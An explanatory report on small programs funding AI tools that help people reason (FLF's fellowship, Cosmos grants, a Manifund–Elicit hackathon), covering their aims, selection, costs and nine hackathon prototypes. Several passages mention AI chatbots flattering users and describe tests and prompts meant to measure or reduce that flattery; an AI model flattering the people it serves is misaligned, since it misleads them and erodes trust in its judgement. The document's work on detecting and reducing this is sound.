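# Fellowships, grants and hackathons for AI tools that help people reason

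## The programs, their organisers and their shared aim

"AI for human reasoning" refers to AI tools meant to improve people's own understanding, judgement and coordination without taking over these tasks. Since 2024, a few small programs have paid people to build prototypes of such tools. The Future of Life Foundation (FLF), a nonprofit that starts new organisations, ran a fellowship in 2025 and a prize competition in 2026. The Cosmos Institute, a nonprofit that promotes what it calls human flourishing in the age of AI, gives small grants. Manifund, which runs a website for funding charitable projects, and Elicit, a company that makes AI research tools, held a one-day hackathon in 2025.

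FLF's definition of the field covers capabilities that improve understanding by more than they complicate the world. The second half excludes a lot. For example, a tool that lets its user write ten times as many reports may help that user but leave everyone else with more to read.

In the Future of Life Institute's January 2026 podcast *How AI Can Help Humanity Reason Better (with Oly Sourbut)*, FLF researcher Oliver Sourbut discussed collective fact-checking and scenario planning. With such tools, a reader who sees a doubtful claim online could check what others have found out about it, and a town council could explore the likely results of each option before voting. A negotiation tool might take confidential statements from two parties and look for terms that both would accept.

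Many people in the field prefer the term "AI for epistemics", where epistemics means how well a person or group forms true beliefs and corrects false ones. This term is slightly broader than "AI tools that help people reason". *Hackathon categories*, the ideas document that Owen Cotton-Barratt, Raymond Douglas and Ben Goldhaber prepared for the 2025 event, also includes work on truth-seeking in AI systems, provided it is transparent. For example, an attempt to make a chatbot flatter its users less would qualify.

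The programs give out money in different ways. A fellowship pays people to work full time on their own projects for a fixed period, with mentors. A fast grant is a small award that a funder decides on within weeks, based on a short application. Cosmos Institute's *Cosmos Grants*, for example, offers up to $10,000 and 90 days to build a prototype. At a hackathon, teams build and show a working demonstration in a day or a few days. A prize pays out only after the work is done, so entrants bear the risk of failure. FLF set aside about $200,000 for the prize competition that Sourbut and Jacobson announced in *Lab Leaks, Black Holes, and Eggs* on 4 June 2026. An incubator helps a project become an organisation by providing money, founders or operational help.

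### The case for funding

The organisers are concerned about the speed of AI progress. The Future of Life Foundation's *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning* warns that leaders facing rapid, high-stakes change may be disoriented, misread their situation or fail to act together. Andreas Stuhlmüller, Elicit's chief executive, made a more modest argument in his opening speech at the hackathon, reproduced in Manifund's *AI for Epistemics Hackathon*. He expects people and organisations to make mistakes for "relatively uninteresting reasons", chiefly because they won't have had time to think things through. His argument is easier for a sceptic to accept, since it holds even if no catastrophe is likely.

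*AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) gives the fullest explanation of why a charity should pay for useful tools that companies ought to build anyway. The essay is by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. Forethought expects market forces to produce valuable applications soon after they become feasible, and thinks nobody should expect to bring one forward by decades. But it argues that "the market has gaps, and needs time to work". Outside money might gain only a few weeks or months for an obviously profitable or fashionable tool, but many months or even years for one that is hard to picture or that few customers would pay for.

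Getting a tool a few months earlier can matter when AI is improving quickly, because capabilities can change considerably in that time and a small push can change which of two arrives first. A system for checking compliance with a treaty is much more useful if it arrives before the dangerous technology it monitors than after. Forethought adds that a group can speed up a helpful tool on its own, whereas slowing down a harmful one may need wide agreement. The argument is coherent, but it rests on reasoning about incentives, and the essay gives no example of a grant that demonstrably brought a tool forward.

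The Cosmos Institute makes a narrower claim about the gap in *Cosmos Grants are back!*, which announces its 2026 round. It says the projects it wants often move too fast, or are at too early a stage, for traditional research funders, and may not fit the commercial priorities of a for-profit laboratory. This claim is about who funds prototypes today, so it doesn't depend on the order in which future technologies arrive.

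Stuhlmüller told the hackathon's participants that models had become good and cheap enough to check every sentence of a document or review all scientific papers, and that building a working demonstration now took little more than pasting a project description into a coding tool. Austin Chen of Manifund called AI for epistemics "a tiny field" and guessed that nearly everyone who cared about it was among the roughly 40 people in the room. If he is right, a Saturday hackathon with $10,000 in prizes can reach a large share of the people who might do the work.

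But if anyone can build a demonstration in an afternoon, there is also less need to fund one. Forethought's later article *AI for AI for Epistemics* argues that development effort is still a bottleneck, because several tools that could work well with current models do not exist yet. As AI takes over more research and programming, the harder parts become getting computing power, persuading people to trust and adopt the right tools, and knowing whether a tool makes its users' beliefs more accurate. Forecasts can be scored against events, but it is much harder to tell whether a conceptual explanation has clarified something or merely satisfied the reader. Forethought still favours building early versions, partly because the first tools to win trust may be difficult to displace. On this view, a prototype is worth funding mainly for what it teaches about users and testing, and a program that stops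 at the demonstration is funding work that is getting cheaper anyway.

The people making these arguments are closely connected, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among strangers would be. The Future of Life Foundation (FLF) supported Cotton-Barratt's work on the Forethought essay (Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt, 2025, *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security*), and he helped write the hackathon's list of ideas. Stuhlmüller and Chen, who organised the hackathon, gave feedback or other help on the 2026 competition, according to FLF's *Lab Leaks, Black Holes, and Eggs*.

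### Avoiding catastrophe and preserving autonomy

FLF justifies its fellowship by its possible effect on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. It thinks AI tools that help people reason "could be decisive". Its argument is that if everyone can understand what is happening, reach decisions they stand behind and coordinate with others, competitors have a way out of a dangerous race and leaders make fewer catastrophic misjudgements. FLF expects this to matter whether AI advances gradually or suddenly.

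The Cosmos Institute rejected that framing from the start. In its founding statement, it sides with neither "existential pessimism", which would pause AI, nor accelerationism, which treats technology as an end in itself. It considers a pause unwise, and impossible in an open society. (FLF's sister organisation, the Future of Life Institute, published the best-known open letter calling for one, in 2023.) Cosmos builds on three ideas: reason, which it takes from John Stuart Mill's defence of open debate; decentralisation, from Alexis de Tocqueville's account of voluntary associations in America; and autonomy, from Aristotle. It uses "autonomy" to mean a person's capacity to deliberate and decide without undue deference to AI. It warns of an "autocomplete for life", in which people accept easy answers and gradually stop inquiring.

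In May 2025, the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), an American free-speech group, joined Cosmos in a $1 million program of grants in cash and computing credits. FIRE (2025) added a political fear to the personal one, warning that AI systems could become a "shadow censor", with hidden ranking rules that keep dissenting ideas out of sight. It wants to fund AI that instead surfaces counter-arguments and prompts people to check the evidence and their own biases.

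Funders with either outlook would often support the same software, such as a tool that shows a minister the best case against her plan. They would disagree about a system that gives her the right answer, which she adopts without examining it. If the aim is to avoid disaster, that is a good result, at least in the short term, but Cosmos would count it as a loss because she has not exercised her judgement. The difference is one of emphasis, since FLF also says that it wants a future that "robustly empowers humans". The two outlooks differ more on coordination. Forethought's list of promising tools includes AI that verifies treaties and might even enforce some of their provisions, while Cosmos warns that top-down governance inspired by fears about AI safety can erode individual freedom.

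FLF acknowledges that better reasoning also helps people with bad aims. It hopes the tools will stop narrow interests from exploiting less coordinated groups, but Forethought warns that a small clique could use the same tools to coordinate better, and so gain and keep power at everyone else's expense. Tools for making binding commitments could also make threats more credible and set off a race to extort opponents. Forethought also worries that people who rely on AI tools will let their critical reasoning atrophy, which is close to the Cosmos Institute's central concern. These risks are not an argument against every tool, but they mean that who gets access, and how early, matters as much as how well the software works.

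### The organisers

FLF is separate from the Future of Life Institute, which has funded it. Anthony Aguirre, the Institute's executive director, said in an interview with Filan (2025) that the Institute makes grants and works on AI policy, while FLF incubates new organisations. FLF supplies seed funding, finds their leaders, helps design what they will do and gives early operational support. Its stated goal is three to five new organisations a year.

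When the interview appeared in February 2025, the Future of Life Foundation (FLF) was still some way from that. It had a staff of two and, by Aguirre's account, had fully launched one organisation, CARMA, a technical AI policy group under Richard Mallah. It had also taken over Wise Ancestors, a project originally funded by the Institute that works to prevent the extinction of non-human species and back up their genetic data. Neither builds reasoning tools, so the fellowship that followed took FLF into a new subject. It was also a new way for FLF to find founders. FLF described the fellowship as "somewhere between a research fellowship and a startup incubator", and said it might offer some fellows further support or help in launching an organisation.

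The Cosmos Institute, founded by Brendan McCord, became public in early September 2024, when Wiggers (2024) reported its new grant program and AI laboratory in *The Cosmos Institute, whose founding fellows include Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark*. The laboratory, led by the philosopher Philipp Koralus at the University of Oxford, aims to turn philosophical principles into open-source software. Cosmos modelled its grants on Emergent Ventures, the economist Tyler Cowen's program of quick awards with little paperwork. The institute's *Announcing Cosmos Grants* calls the grants its "experimental arm" and allows for essays and research as well as prototypes.

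Bi's *Introducing Cosmos* distinguishes the nonprofit Cosmos Institute, which handles education, fellowships and grants, from Cosmos Holdings, a for-profit company that incubates and invests in startups. Bi is a founding member of Cosmos and was among its first grantees. A builder could in principle go from a grant to a fellowship and then to investment without leaving the Cosmos network. FLF is a nonprofit incubator, so it would have to provide that path through new organisations and other funders.

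Elicit, which worked with Manifund on the hackathon, makes tools for high-quality reasoning, starting with science. Before large language models, Stuhlmüller had founded a nonprofit, Ought, to work on the same problem. He first proposed a grants program or a fellowship to Chen. Chen persuaded him to hold a hackathon instead, arguing that people take more risks when a project doesn't have to last beyond the day, that a deadline forces them to build, and that the event would help the few people in the field meet.

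### From essays to prototypes

The first program was an essay competition on the automation of wisdom and philosophy, which drew 90 entries in 2024. AI Impacts published the results in *Winners of the Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy*. The prizes totalled $25,000, with four top prizes of $7,000, $6,000, $4,000 and $3,000 and ten of $500.

Rudolf Laine won the largest prize for essays arguing that much of wisdom comes from "amortised optimisation", which means reusing what past experience has already worked out, whereas direct optimisation searches for a solution from scratch. David Manley, a philosopher at the University of Michigan and one of the four judges, was not fully persuaded. He replied that following inherited practice is wise only when a person can see why it deserves trust in the case at hand. He doubted that anyone should want AI systems whose apparently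 deep insights people accept without transparent reasoning. Anyone who designs a reasoning tool must likewise choose whether it gives a verdict or lays out the steps for the user to check. Another judge, Linh Chi Nguyen, had reservations about highly conceptual work in general, because its path to practical effect is long. The later programs put most of their money into things that people could try.

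Organisations outside this circle have run programs with overlapping aims:

- The Mozilla Foundation, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, launched an incubator in November 2025. Mozilla Foundation's *Good tech needs more runway* (2025) promised $1 million in total to ten projects on AI and democracy in the next cohort. The application form from the Mozilla Foundation offered up to ten projects $50,000 each for 12 months, which makes $500,000, and asked for technology that people were already using. Mozilla thus starts roughly where a fast grant ends, and it concentrates on matching a product with a community and with Mozilla Foundation mentors and funders.
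- The Council of Europe held a democracy hackathon with four challenge tracks, each with its own jury. A team called LUMEN won the track on detecting coordinated inauthentic behaviour, in which networks of accounts pose as independent people, and ALL FOR ONE won the one on detecting hate speech while preserving privacy. These tools police the information that reaches people more than they help anyone reason about it.
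- The Collective Intelligence Project, which works on democratic governance of AI and on AI that enhances collective intelligence, ran a contest called the Global Dialogues Challenge. OpenAI hosted the event that announced the winners, and the judges included Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, and Nabiha Syed, the Mozilla Foundation's executive director.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | Essay competition on the automation of wisdom and philosophy |
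| September 2024 | The Cosmos Institute launches publicly |
| 1 November 2024 | Applications close for the first public round of Cosmos grants |
| Early 2025 | Manifund and Elicit hold the AI for Epistemics hackathon |
| 14 March 2025 | Forethought publishes its case for speeding up helpful AI tools |
| 16 May 2025 | FIRE and Cosmos open their $1 million truth-seeking program |
| 14 July to 3 October 2025 | FLF runs its fellowship |
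| 6 November 2025 | Mozilla launches its incubator |
| 16 March 2026 | Applications close for Mozilla's cohort on democracy and AI |
| 4 June 2026 | FLF announces its prize competition, with entries due on 19 July |
| 26 July 2026 | Applications close for the 2026 round of Cosmos grants |
| Late November 2026 | The last 90-day projects from that round fall due, if Cosmos kept to its four-week decision time |

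FLF had not committed to a second fellowship when a reader of Forethought's newsletter asked about one. The reply was that more fellowships were under consideration but uncertain, and that several projects from 2025 were continuing, several of them with FLF's support.

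## How the fellowship, the grants and the hackathon choose projects

The three programs choose at different stages of a project. FLF picks people and pays them while they work out what to build. The Cosmos Institute picks proposals and the people behind them, and pays for a first version. Manifund and Elicit chose almost nothing before their hackathon. Participants built what they liked, and judges compared the results the same day.

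| | FLF fellowship, 2025 | Cosmos grants, 2026 round | AI for Epistemics hackathon, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | $25,000 to $50,000, plus $5,000 for computing | Typically $1,000 to $10,000 | Three winners shared $10,000 |
| Duration | 12 weeks, full time | 90 days | About eight hours |
| Eligibility | Anyone, in any country; no required background | Anyone; no credentials needed | Anyone who attended |
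| Criteria | A record of finished projects and a "doer" mentality | Talent, and an idea that can become a demonstration | The judges' view of a live demonstration |
| Who decides | FLF, after an interview | A team led by Alex Komoroske, Zoe Weinberg and Darren Zhu | Judges at the event |
| Owed at the end | A pilot project, which FLF invites fellows to present to funders | A major deliverable, such as a working prototype | Nothing |

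### Twelve weeks of paid work

FLF's job posting, *AI for Human Reasoning Fellowship*, invited professionals, entrepreneurs and people early in their careers to apply from anywhere. Applicants sent a CV and short written answers, and FLF interviewed the promising ones. It wanted people who had finished projects before. That is sensible because fellows would have no boss and only 12 weeks, though it counts against talented beginners who have not yet finished a project.

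Fellows chose their own projects within two broad areas, epistemics and coordination, and could bring one they had already started. The Future of Life Foundation offered them a shared office in the San Francisco Bay Area and discussions with experts. It expected them to explore possible applications first, then write roadmaps and build prototypes. A fellow could therefore arrive without a finished plan, whereas a 90-day grant leaves less time for planning.

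The process was quick for a program of this size. Applications closed on 9 June 2025 and the fellowship began on 14 July, so FLF had five weeks to read applications, hold interviews and get people started. Cosmos takes about as long to decide on a much smaller grant.

FLF did not promise fellows funding after the 12 weeks, and it would not directly support for-profit work. Fellows who wanted to continue had to persuade a funder at the closing presentations, and FLF was one of the potential funders. The presentations were in effect a second round of selection, in which funders could see a prototype. The rule on for-profit work fits a charity, but it makes it harder to continue with a tool that would survive best as a company.

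### Small grants in the style of Emergent Ventures

The Cosmos Institute accepts individuals and teams, with new or existing projects, if they can produce something substantial in 90 days. Most applicants are individuals. Cosmos reviews applications as they arrive and aims to decide in about four weeks. Its first public round closed on 1 November 2024, but staff told waiting applicants that a "very large volume of applications" had delayed replies until 6 December.

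The grants have two main tracks. The autonomy track funds tools and research that help people practise their own judgement. For example, a project might make users defend an idea aloud before a chatbot comments on it. The truth-seeking track funds projects that keep ideas open to challenge and keep human judgement involved in producing knowledge. Cosmos fears that if AI gives everyone the same confident answer, the disagreements that expose errors will become rarer.

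Cosmos runs the truth-seeking track with FIRE. The computing credits in their $1 million pool come from Prime Intellect, which offers a platform for decentralised AI development. Neither partner has said how much of the pool is cash, so dividing $1 million by the number of projects would not give the average cash grant. At the launch in May 2025, FIRE called for open-source software, such as an AI that challenges a user's assumptions, a debate arena where models argue while a crowd scores them, and a tamper-proof public record of a model's answers. It promised to consider the best projects for a symposium in Austin that December.

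The themes can change between rounds. In *Truth-seeking AI Accelerates* (2025), Cosmos Institute asked for ways to identify AI-generated material, file formats that resist censorship, and new versions of Community Notes, the system that lets users of the social network X write corrections to misleading posts and rate each other's corrections.

The Cosmos Institute also offers grants through two narrower routes. People who attend a seminar on philosophy and AI at Oxford can pitch for a grant there. A scholarship track run with the Institute for Humane Studies, an American organisation that supports classical liberal scholars, typically pays less than $5,000 towards AI tools for research. Cosmos limits that track to faculty, graduate students and academic researchers, so its "no credentials" rule applies only to the main tracks.

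The Cosmos grants follow the model of Emergent Ventures, which Tyler Cowen runs at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University. Cowen, who is also a founding fellow of Cosmos, set out the rules in *Emergent Ventures, a new project to help foment enlightenment* (2018), on his blog Marginal Revolution. Applicants write at most 1,500 words. Cowen reads every application himself, with no committee to remove the "crazy" ones first. Winners typically have to write a report of one or two pages about a year later, on the theory that anyone who can't show progress in a short report probably hasn't made any.

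Cowen sends many proposals to outside reviewers who know technical areas he doesn't know well, but he makes the final decision alone. He gives no feedback to people he turns down, because there are too many of them. In the Mercatus Center's *A Behind-The-Scenes Look at Emergent Ventures so Far*, he said the applications that narrowly miss include ambitious ones that lack the detail to convince him they are feasible, and clever ones in fields that already have plenty of money.

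Cowen's method takes so much of his time that he did not expect to expand it tenfold. Instead, he said in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Tyler Cowen’s Free-Market Think Tank Takes Innovative Approach to Tech Grants* (2019) that he wanted "a dozen or 20 other people" to set up their own versions.

Cosmos changed the model by setting fixed themes, whereas Cowen will consider almost any project that might improve the world. Cosmos asks for a prototype after 90 days, while Cowen asks for a short report after a year. Cosmos grants are also smaller. They usually go no higher than $10,000, while the median Emergent Ventures grant in 2019 was between $10,000 and $25,000.

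The largest change is that Cosmos has a team instead of a single judge. A single judge can back an idea that everyone else thinks is absurd, which was much of the point of Emergent Ventures. A team depends less on one person's taste and can handle more applications, but it may favour proposals that nobody objects to. Cosmos doesn't explain in its calls for applications how the leaders settle disagreements, so outsiders can't tell how much of Cowen's appetite for risk it has kept.

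### Open entry and live judging

Hackathon participants could choose from a list of suggestions or ignore it. *Hackathon categories* groups the suggestions under three headings:

- Tools for thought help people work through a problem. In a project called Honest Friend, one prompt would draw out the harshest criticisms of a piece of writing, and a second AI persona would pass them on in a blunt but sympathetic way. Crux Finder would interview two people who disagree, guess what lies behind the disagreement, show both of them a summary and then repeat the process with their replies.
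- Tools for awareness help people make sense of what they read. Argument Parser would separate a text's evidence, assumptions and inferences. Community Notes for Everything would offer missing context for any sentence on any website.
- Epistemic evals measure how truthful or precise AI systems are. To test for flattery, a program would ask a model the same question several times with different hints about what the user wants to hear. A second model would then score, from 0 to 10, how far the answers shifted. Another test would count "microlies", with a blatant falsehood as one lie and smaller inaccuracies as fractions of one.

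The hackathon list and the Cosmos call both include Community Notes, but they differ on the role of human judgement. One option on the hackathon list was to create simulated people with different biases and let them vote on which notes to show. Cosmos wanted approaches that "retain human judgment", even where a language model helps to handle more notes. A team that replaced all the human raters could therefore have followed the hackathon's suggestion and still made a weak case to Cosmos.

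Few participants seem to have felt bound by the list, though one asked whether the categories were compulsory. They were optional, and Manifund later regretted that this had been unclear. About 40 people attended, teams made roughly ten submissions, and judges assessed nine.

Each team presented to the judges and an audience, who could ask questions. Demonstrations started about five to eight minutes apart, according to the recording's timestamps. The organisers thought this format rewarded showmanship. Manifund's account doesn't include a scoring scheme, but the comments, mostly by Austin Chen, suggest what counted. He praised clear interfaces and tools that people could use immediately, and wrote that one ambitious project had "lost points" because it had no live working demo.

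### How selective the programs are

None of the three programs has published an acceptance rate. FLF has not said how many people applied for its fellowship, so outsiders can't tell how selective it was.

Cosmos Institute gives only a rough idea of what share of applications it funds. *Introducing the First Cohort of AI x Truth-Seeking Grant Winners* announces 27 projects chosen from "hundreds of applications". *AI x Truth-Seeking Grant Winners* uses the same phrase and lists 24 people working on 20 projects, including some from the general track. If "hundreds" means at least 200, Cosmos funded at most 14% of applications in the first round and 10% in the second. With 900 applications in each round, the figures would be 3% and 2%. *Announcing 80 new Cosmos grantees*, which presents Cosmos's largest group so far, doesn't give the number of applications.

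Other funders disclose more about their selection. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, received more than 800 applications in the first round of its Alignment Project, which pays for research on making AI systems behave as intended. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, less than 7.5% of the applications. Mozilla Foundation's *Democracy x AI Cohort* reports 1,073 applications from 114 countries. Mozilla has at most ten places, so it can accept fewer than 1% of them.

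Emergent Ventures had accepted about 10% of roughly 800 applications by May 2020, according to figures from the writer Tony Kulesa that appear in *Tyler Cowen and the Lamplight Model of Talent Curation*. According to the essay, much of the sorting happens before anyone applies, because Cowen's blog attracts people who think somewhat as he does and puts off many others. Harvard relies on its admissions office to sort a huge pool of applicants, so its lower acceptance rate doesn't show that it is choosier than Cowen. Cowen asked his readers to publicise the program in 2018 but later avoided advertising it because he didn't want too many applications.

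The programs also recruit partly through their own networks. FLF announced its fellowship on LessWrong, an online forum where many people discuss AI risk, and Cosmos announces its rounds in its newsletter. This brings in applicants who already understand the subject, but it makes a low acceptance rate less impressive and may miss people outside those networks. A third of the projects judged at the hackathon won a prize, and two of the three winning teams came from Elicit, which had helped to organise the event.

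### Cost per prototype

The published terms allow a rough estimate of what each program pays per prototype. Suppose FLF paid thirty fellows, and each used the full $5,000 for computing and produced one prototype. The fellowship would then have cost $900,000 if everyone received the lowest stipend and $1.65 million if everyone received the highest, or $30,000 to $55,000 per prototype, before FLF's spending on staff, office space and events. If only half of the fellows finished a prototype, each prototype would cost twice as much, $60,000 to $110,000. The cost per prototype would fall if some fellows built several.

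The 80 projects that Cosmos announced in 2026 would cost between $80,000 and $800,000 at its typical grant size. This estimate excludes computing credits, staff time and any larger awards, and it counts every project as a prototype, although some are experiments or studies.

The hackathon's organisers paid $10,000 in prizes, or about $1,100 for each of the nine judged projects. Most of the cost was the participants' time, which was unpaid unless they won. If all 40 people had built for eight hours, their 320 hours would be worth about $17,000 to $33,000 at the fellowship's rates, assuming a 40-hour week, or $1,900 to $3,700 per judged project. The true figure is lower, since some of the 40 came to judge or watch.

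| Program | Direct spending | Projects | Spending per project |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLF fellowship | $900,000 to $1.65 million | 30, if each fellow built one | $30,000 to $55,000 |
| Cosmos, 2026 round | $80,000 to $800,000 | 80 | $1,000 to $10,000 |
| Hackathon | $10,000 | 9 | About $1,100 |

For the cost of one fellow on the lowest stipend, Cosmos could make three grants of $10,000 or thirty of $1,000. But the lowest stipend comes to about $2,100 a week, and a $10,000 grant spread over 90 days comes to less than $800 a week, so many Cosmos grantees would need a job, a university place or savings. This matters less to people who mainly want contacts. Leonard Bogdonoff, who received $10,000 from Emergent Ventures for a database of graffiti, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the money was "not a make-or-break amount" and that access to Cowen's circle was worth much more to him.

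A hackathon team has one day, while a fellow has about 60 working days, enough to abandon a bad idea, interview possible users and start again. Simple demonstrations are now easy to build, so the extra money for a fellowship is well spent only if fellows use their time for this kind of work.

Austin Chen has since moved towards larger sums. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 438* announced Surplus, his 2026 incubator for software that serves the public good, including tools for epistemics. Surplus offered ten founders a seed investment of $100,000 each, plus office space and mentoring, for a program of about 12 weeks. The investment is roughly two to four times what an FLF fellow receives and is meant to start a lasting organisation.

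### Choosing people without testing tools

Both FLF and Cosmos choose people as much as ideas. FLF asked for evidence that applicants finish what they start, and Cosmos looks for "talent and potential". Cosmos also gave Brandon Duderstadt and Hunar Batra grants in 2025 and again in 2026, for different projects. Giving weight to the person is reasonable at such an early stage, because the first idea may well fail and a capable person can find a better one.

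It is harder to tell whether Cosmos gives unknown applicants an equal chance. It requires no credentials, but in its announcements it introduces grantees by their positions at Harvard, Oxford, Google DeepMind and similar places. People with such backgrounds may apply more often or write stronger proposals. Without figures on all applicants, nobody can distinguish these explanations from a preference for prestige.

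None of the programs requires evidence that a tool improves anyone's reasoning. Cosmos chose its first truth-seeking projects for clarity of purpose, technical feasibility and commitment to truth-seeking, and its second group for "technical and moral vision". A writing assistant could meet these standards even if people wrote worse arguments with it than without it.

A proposal for a new tool can reasonably lack evidence that it works, because nobody can test a tool before it exists, but both FLF and Cosmos also accept projects that are already under way. They could also ask every applicant how they plan to find out whether their tool works, and expect an answer by the end of the project. Even a small comparison between people using the tool and people using an ordinary chatbot would be better evidence of its value than a polished demonstration. Running one would take time away from building,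 which matters more in a 90-day project than in a full-time fellowship.

Some grantees choose to run tests anyway. The Cosmos Institute is paying Ari Deller to develop a benchmark that measures whether AI strengthens or weakens the way people form beliefs, and Fiona Gu to run a pilot study on training people to challenge AI reasoning. The Future of Life Foundation added a different kind of practical test to its 2026 competition because it hoped to use the resulting tools when setting its own strategy.

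Before anyone at the hackathon started building, Andreas Stuhlmüller asked the participants what evidence would show that a tool "genuinely improves people's thinking" and isn't just enjoyable to play with. One winning team ran its error detector on 100 published papers, and Manifund praised the team for going beyond one or two favourable examples. The team tested the software's output, but not whether readers who used the detector would judge research any better.

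## Nine projects built in eight hours at the AI for Epistemics hackathon

Manifund and Elicit held their hackathon at Mox, a coworking and events space that Manifund had opened in San Francisco in February 2025. Manifund published its account on 14 March without giving the date of the event. One participant used GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released on 27 February, so the hackathon must have taken place between those dates, probably on Saturday 1 or 8 March.

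The three winning projects were Symphronesis, Squaretable and a detector of serious errors in research papers. Nearly everything known about the day comes from the organisers, who had some reason to make it look good. A few weeks later, Austin Chen listed the hackathon among Mox's achievements when he asked donors to help pay for the space. But he was frank about projects that didn't work and mistakes in the planning, and readers of his account tried some of the tools themselves.

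### Symphronesis

Campbell Hutcheson built Symphronesis for LessWrong, where someone who reads only a post may miss a comment that disputes its main claim. The tool finds passages that commenters disagree with and highlights them in different colours. Readers can hover over a passage and jump to the comment.

The tool leaves readers to decide who is right. If it highlights a passage by mistake, the reader will usually notice on opening the comment. Missing a dispute is more harmful, because readers may assume that nobody has challenged an unmarked passage.

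Hutcheson was interested more broadly in personal software. He argued that programs became mass-produced because they cost so much to write, and that language models now make building an interface for one person affordable. Chen liked the design and thought the concept was reasonable. Lukas Finnveden, who has written about priorities for the field, regretted that Hutcheson had chosen LessWrong, which already has more support of this kind than any other website.

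### Squaretable

David Nachman's Squaretable helps a user choose between options. A language model suggests the options, the factors that matter, a weight for each factor and a value for each option on each factor. The program shows all of this in a table and calculates each option's score by multiplying each value by its factor's weight and adding the results.

Suppose a woman is choosing between a flat in the city and one in the suburbs. The model suggests three factors and rates each flat from 0 to 10:

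| Factor | Weight | City flat | Suburban flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low rent | 30% | 3 | 8 |
| Short commute | 50% | 9 | 4 |
| Quiet | 20% | 4 | 7 |
| **Weighted score** | | **6.2** | **5.8** |

The city flat scores 0.3 × 3 + 0.5 × 9 + 0.2 × 4 = 6.2, so it wins. If she instead gives rent and the commute equal weights of 40%, the suburban flat wins by 6.2 to 5.6. The two flats tie at 5.96 when rent is weighted at 34% and the commute at 46%, so moving just over four percentage points from the commute to rent changes the winner.

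The values matter as much as the weights. The suburban flat would have won under the original weights, by 6.3 to 6.2, if the model had given its commute a 5 instead of a 4. The choice of factors can also skew the result. Adding "travel costs", for example, would partly count the commute twice. A weighted sum also lets strengths make up for any weakness, so the city flat could come first even if she couldn't afford the rent.

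The table is useful because she can see all these assumptions and change them. If a chatbot just recommended the city flat, she might not realise how much the advice depended on the commute. But someone who accepts the model's numbers gets a precise-looking score based on guesses. According to Manifund, Nachman didn't seem to think the model's results were very good. Stuhlmüller suggested adding the columns one at a time, so that users could check each as it appeared.

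### The retraction detector

Panda Smith and Charlie George, who work at Elicit, built a tool that looks for errors serious enough to justify retracting a published paper. It reasons only from the paper's content, not from details such as who wrote it, so a famous author gets no special treatment. But it also can't use some good warning signs, such as an author's earlier retractions. They called the project "Detecting Fraudulent Research", though contradictions in a paper may be honest mistakes, and competent fraud may not contain any.

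The judges found this the most enjoyable project to play with, and Chen thought it could go viral. The team tried it on 100 papers. Smith had expected modern models to catch some bad papers but was surprised by how many there seemed to be.

A large number of warnings can mean that many papers are bad or that the detector raises too many false alarms. Smith said the team had measured how well the technique worked, but Manifund didn't report any error rates. Error rates are especially important when serious errors are rare. Suppose 10 papers in 1,000 deserve retraction, and a detector catches 90% of these but also flags 10% of the sound papers. It would flag 9 bad papers and 99 sound ones, so only one warning in twelve would be correct.

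One reader of Manifund's account tried the detector on a paper dated 12 December 2024. The tool mistook this for a future date, labelled it "extremely problematic" and gave the paper a 90% retraction score, although it rated the rest of the paper as fine. A second run gave 85%. On another paper, the tool produced nothing at first and then a mostly sound analysis. After that, every attempt ended in an error message.

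The date problem probably arose because a language model is trained on text collected up to a certain point and has no access to today's date unless someone supplies it. The team could fix this by adding the date to the instructions. The scoring is harder to fix, because one false objection outweighed the tool's otherwise favorable assessment of a paper. Running the tool again didn't help, because the model repeated the mistake. A user who saw only the scores of 90% and 85% might have taken their agreement as confirmation.

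Chen replied that everyone at a hackathon is trying to get something "that works at all", and that working well is a "pipe dream". That is a fair defence of a project built in eight hours. But this one won a prize and had been tested more than most of its rivals, and it failed on the first paper this reader tried.

### The other six projects

- Question Generator, by Gustavo Lacerda, is a browser extension that suggests forecasting questions about the news story on the page. Users can then post a question on Manifold, a prediction-market site that Chen started. Chen liked the format but wasn't sure that the questions were any good.
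- Manifund Eval, by Ben Rachbach and William Saunders, screens all the projects seeking money on Manifund and explains how each might help the arrival of advanced AI go well. "I actually need this," Stuhlmüller said. Chen was less impressed by the scores and reasoning, though he admitted that he might be biased because his own attempt at a similar tool had been only okay.
- Artificial Collective Intelligence, by Evan Hadfield, looks for statements that people with different views can accept. It resembles Polis, a platform on which participants submit statements and vote on each other's, but language models play some of the participants. Chen considered it the most ambitious entry and could imagine it becoming his favourite with more work, but Hadfield had no live demonstration.
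- Thought Logger and Cyborg Extension, by Raymond Arnold, is a pair of tools. One records what a user types and the other runs saved prompts on the record. Arnold used them to generate predictions about his own projects, such as whether three users would spontaneously report that his product had helped them. Chen thought that the tools suited Arnold's habits too closely to spread easily.
- Tilman Bayer used a Google model to look for "double cruxes" in a long-running New York Times series of debates between a conservative and a liberal columnist. A double crux is a claim that both sides' positions depend on, so that either person would reconsider after changing their mind about it. Bayer wanted to track how the columnists' views had shifted over the years. Chen doubted that the concept had broad appeal, and this project also lacked a working demonstration.
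- Oliver Habryka wrote a set of instructions to make GPT-4.5 argue with him instead of flattering him. Chen praised him for entering a project that needed no programming and that anyone could use at once.

Habryka's instructions got mixed reviews from readers. One found that they made Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wordier and led it to force in irrelevant references. Another tried them with Anthropic's Claude on the outline of a technical paper. Claude kept to the proposed structure without the instructions, but with them it criticised the structure and changed the writer's mind. By then, Habryka had moved to a newer OpenAI model and found the instructions less helpful with it.

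Changing a writer's mind is closer to the field's aim than producing an attractive interface, but this was one person's experience with one outline. The writer may also have judged the advice better partly because it sounded more critical. The flattery test in *Hackathon categories*, the hackathon's list of ideas, would have been a suitable check. Running it with and without Habryka's instructions would have shown whether they made the model flatter less or only made it harsher. The list had a category for measuring the truthfulness of AI systems, but all nine entries were tools or analyses.

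### What a working demonstration proves

Stuhlmüller had been somewhat optimistic about how easily people could build a working demonstration in March 2025. At least two of the nine projects had no working demonstration after eight hours. Arnold did have one, but had brought two existing tools and spent the day on a new prompt for them.

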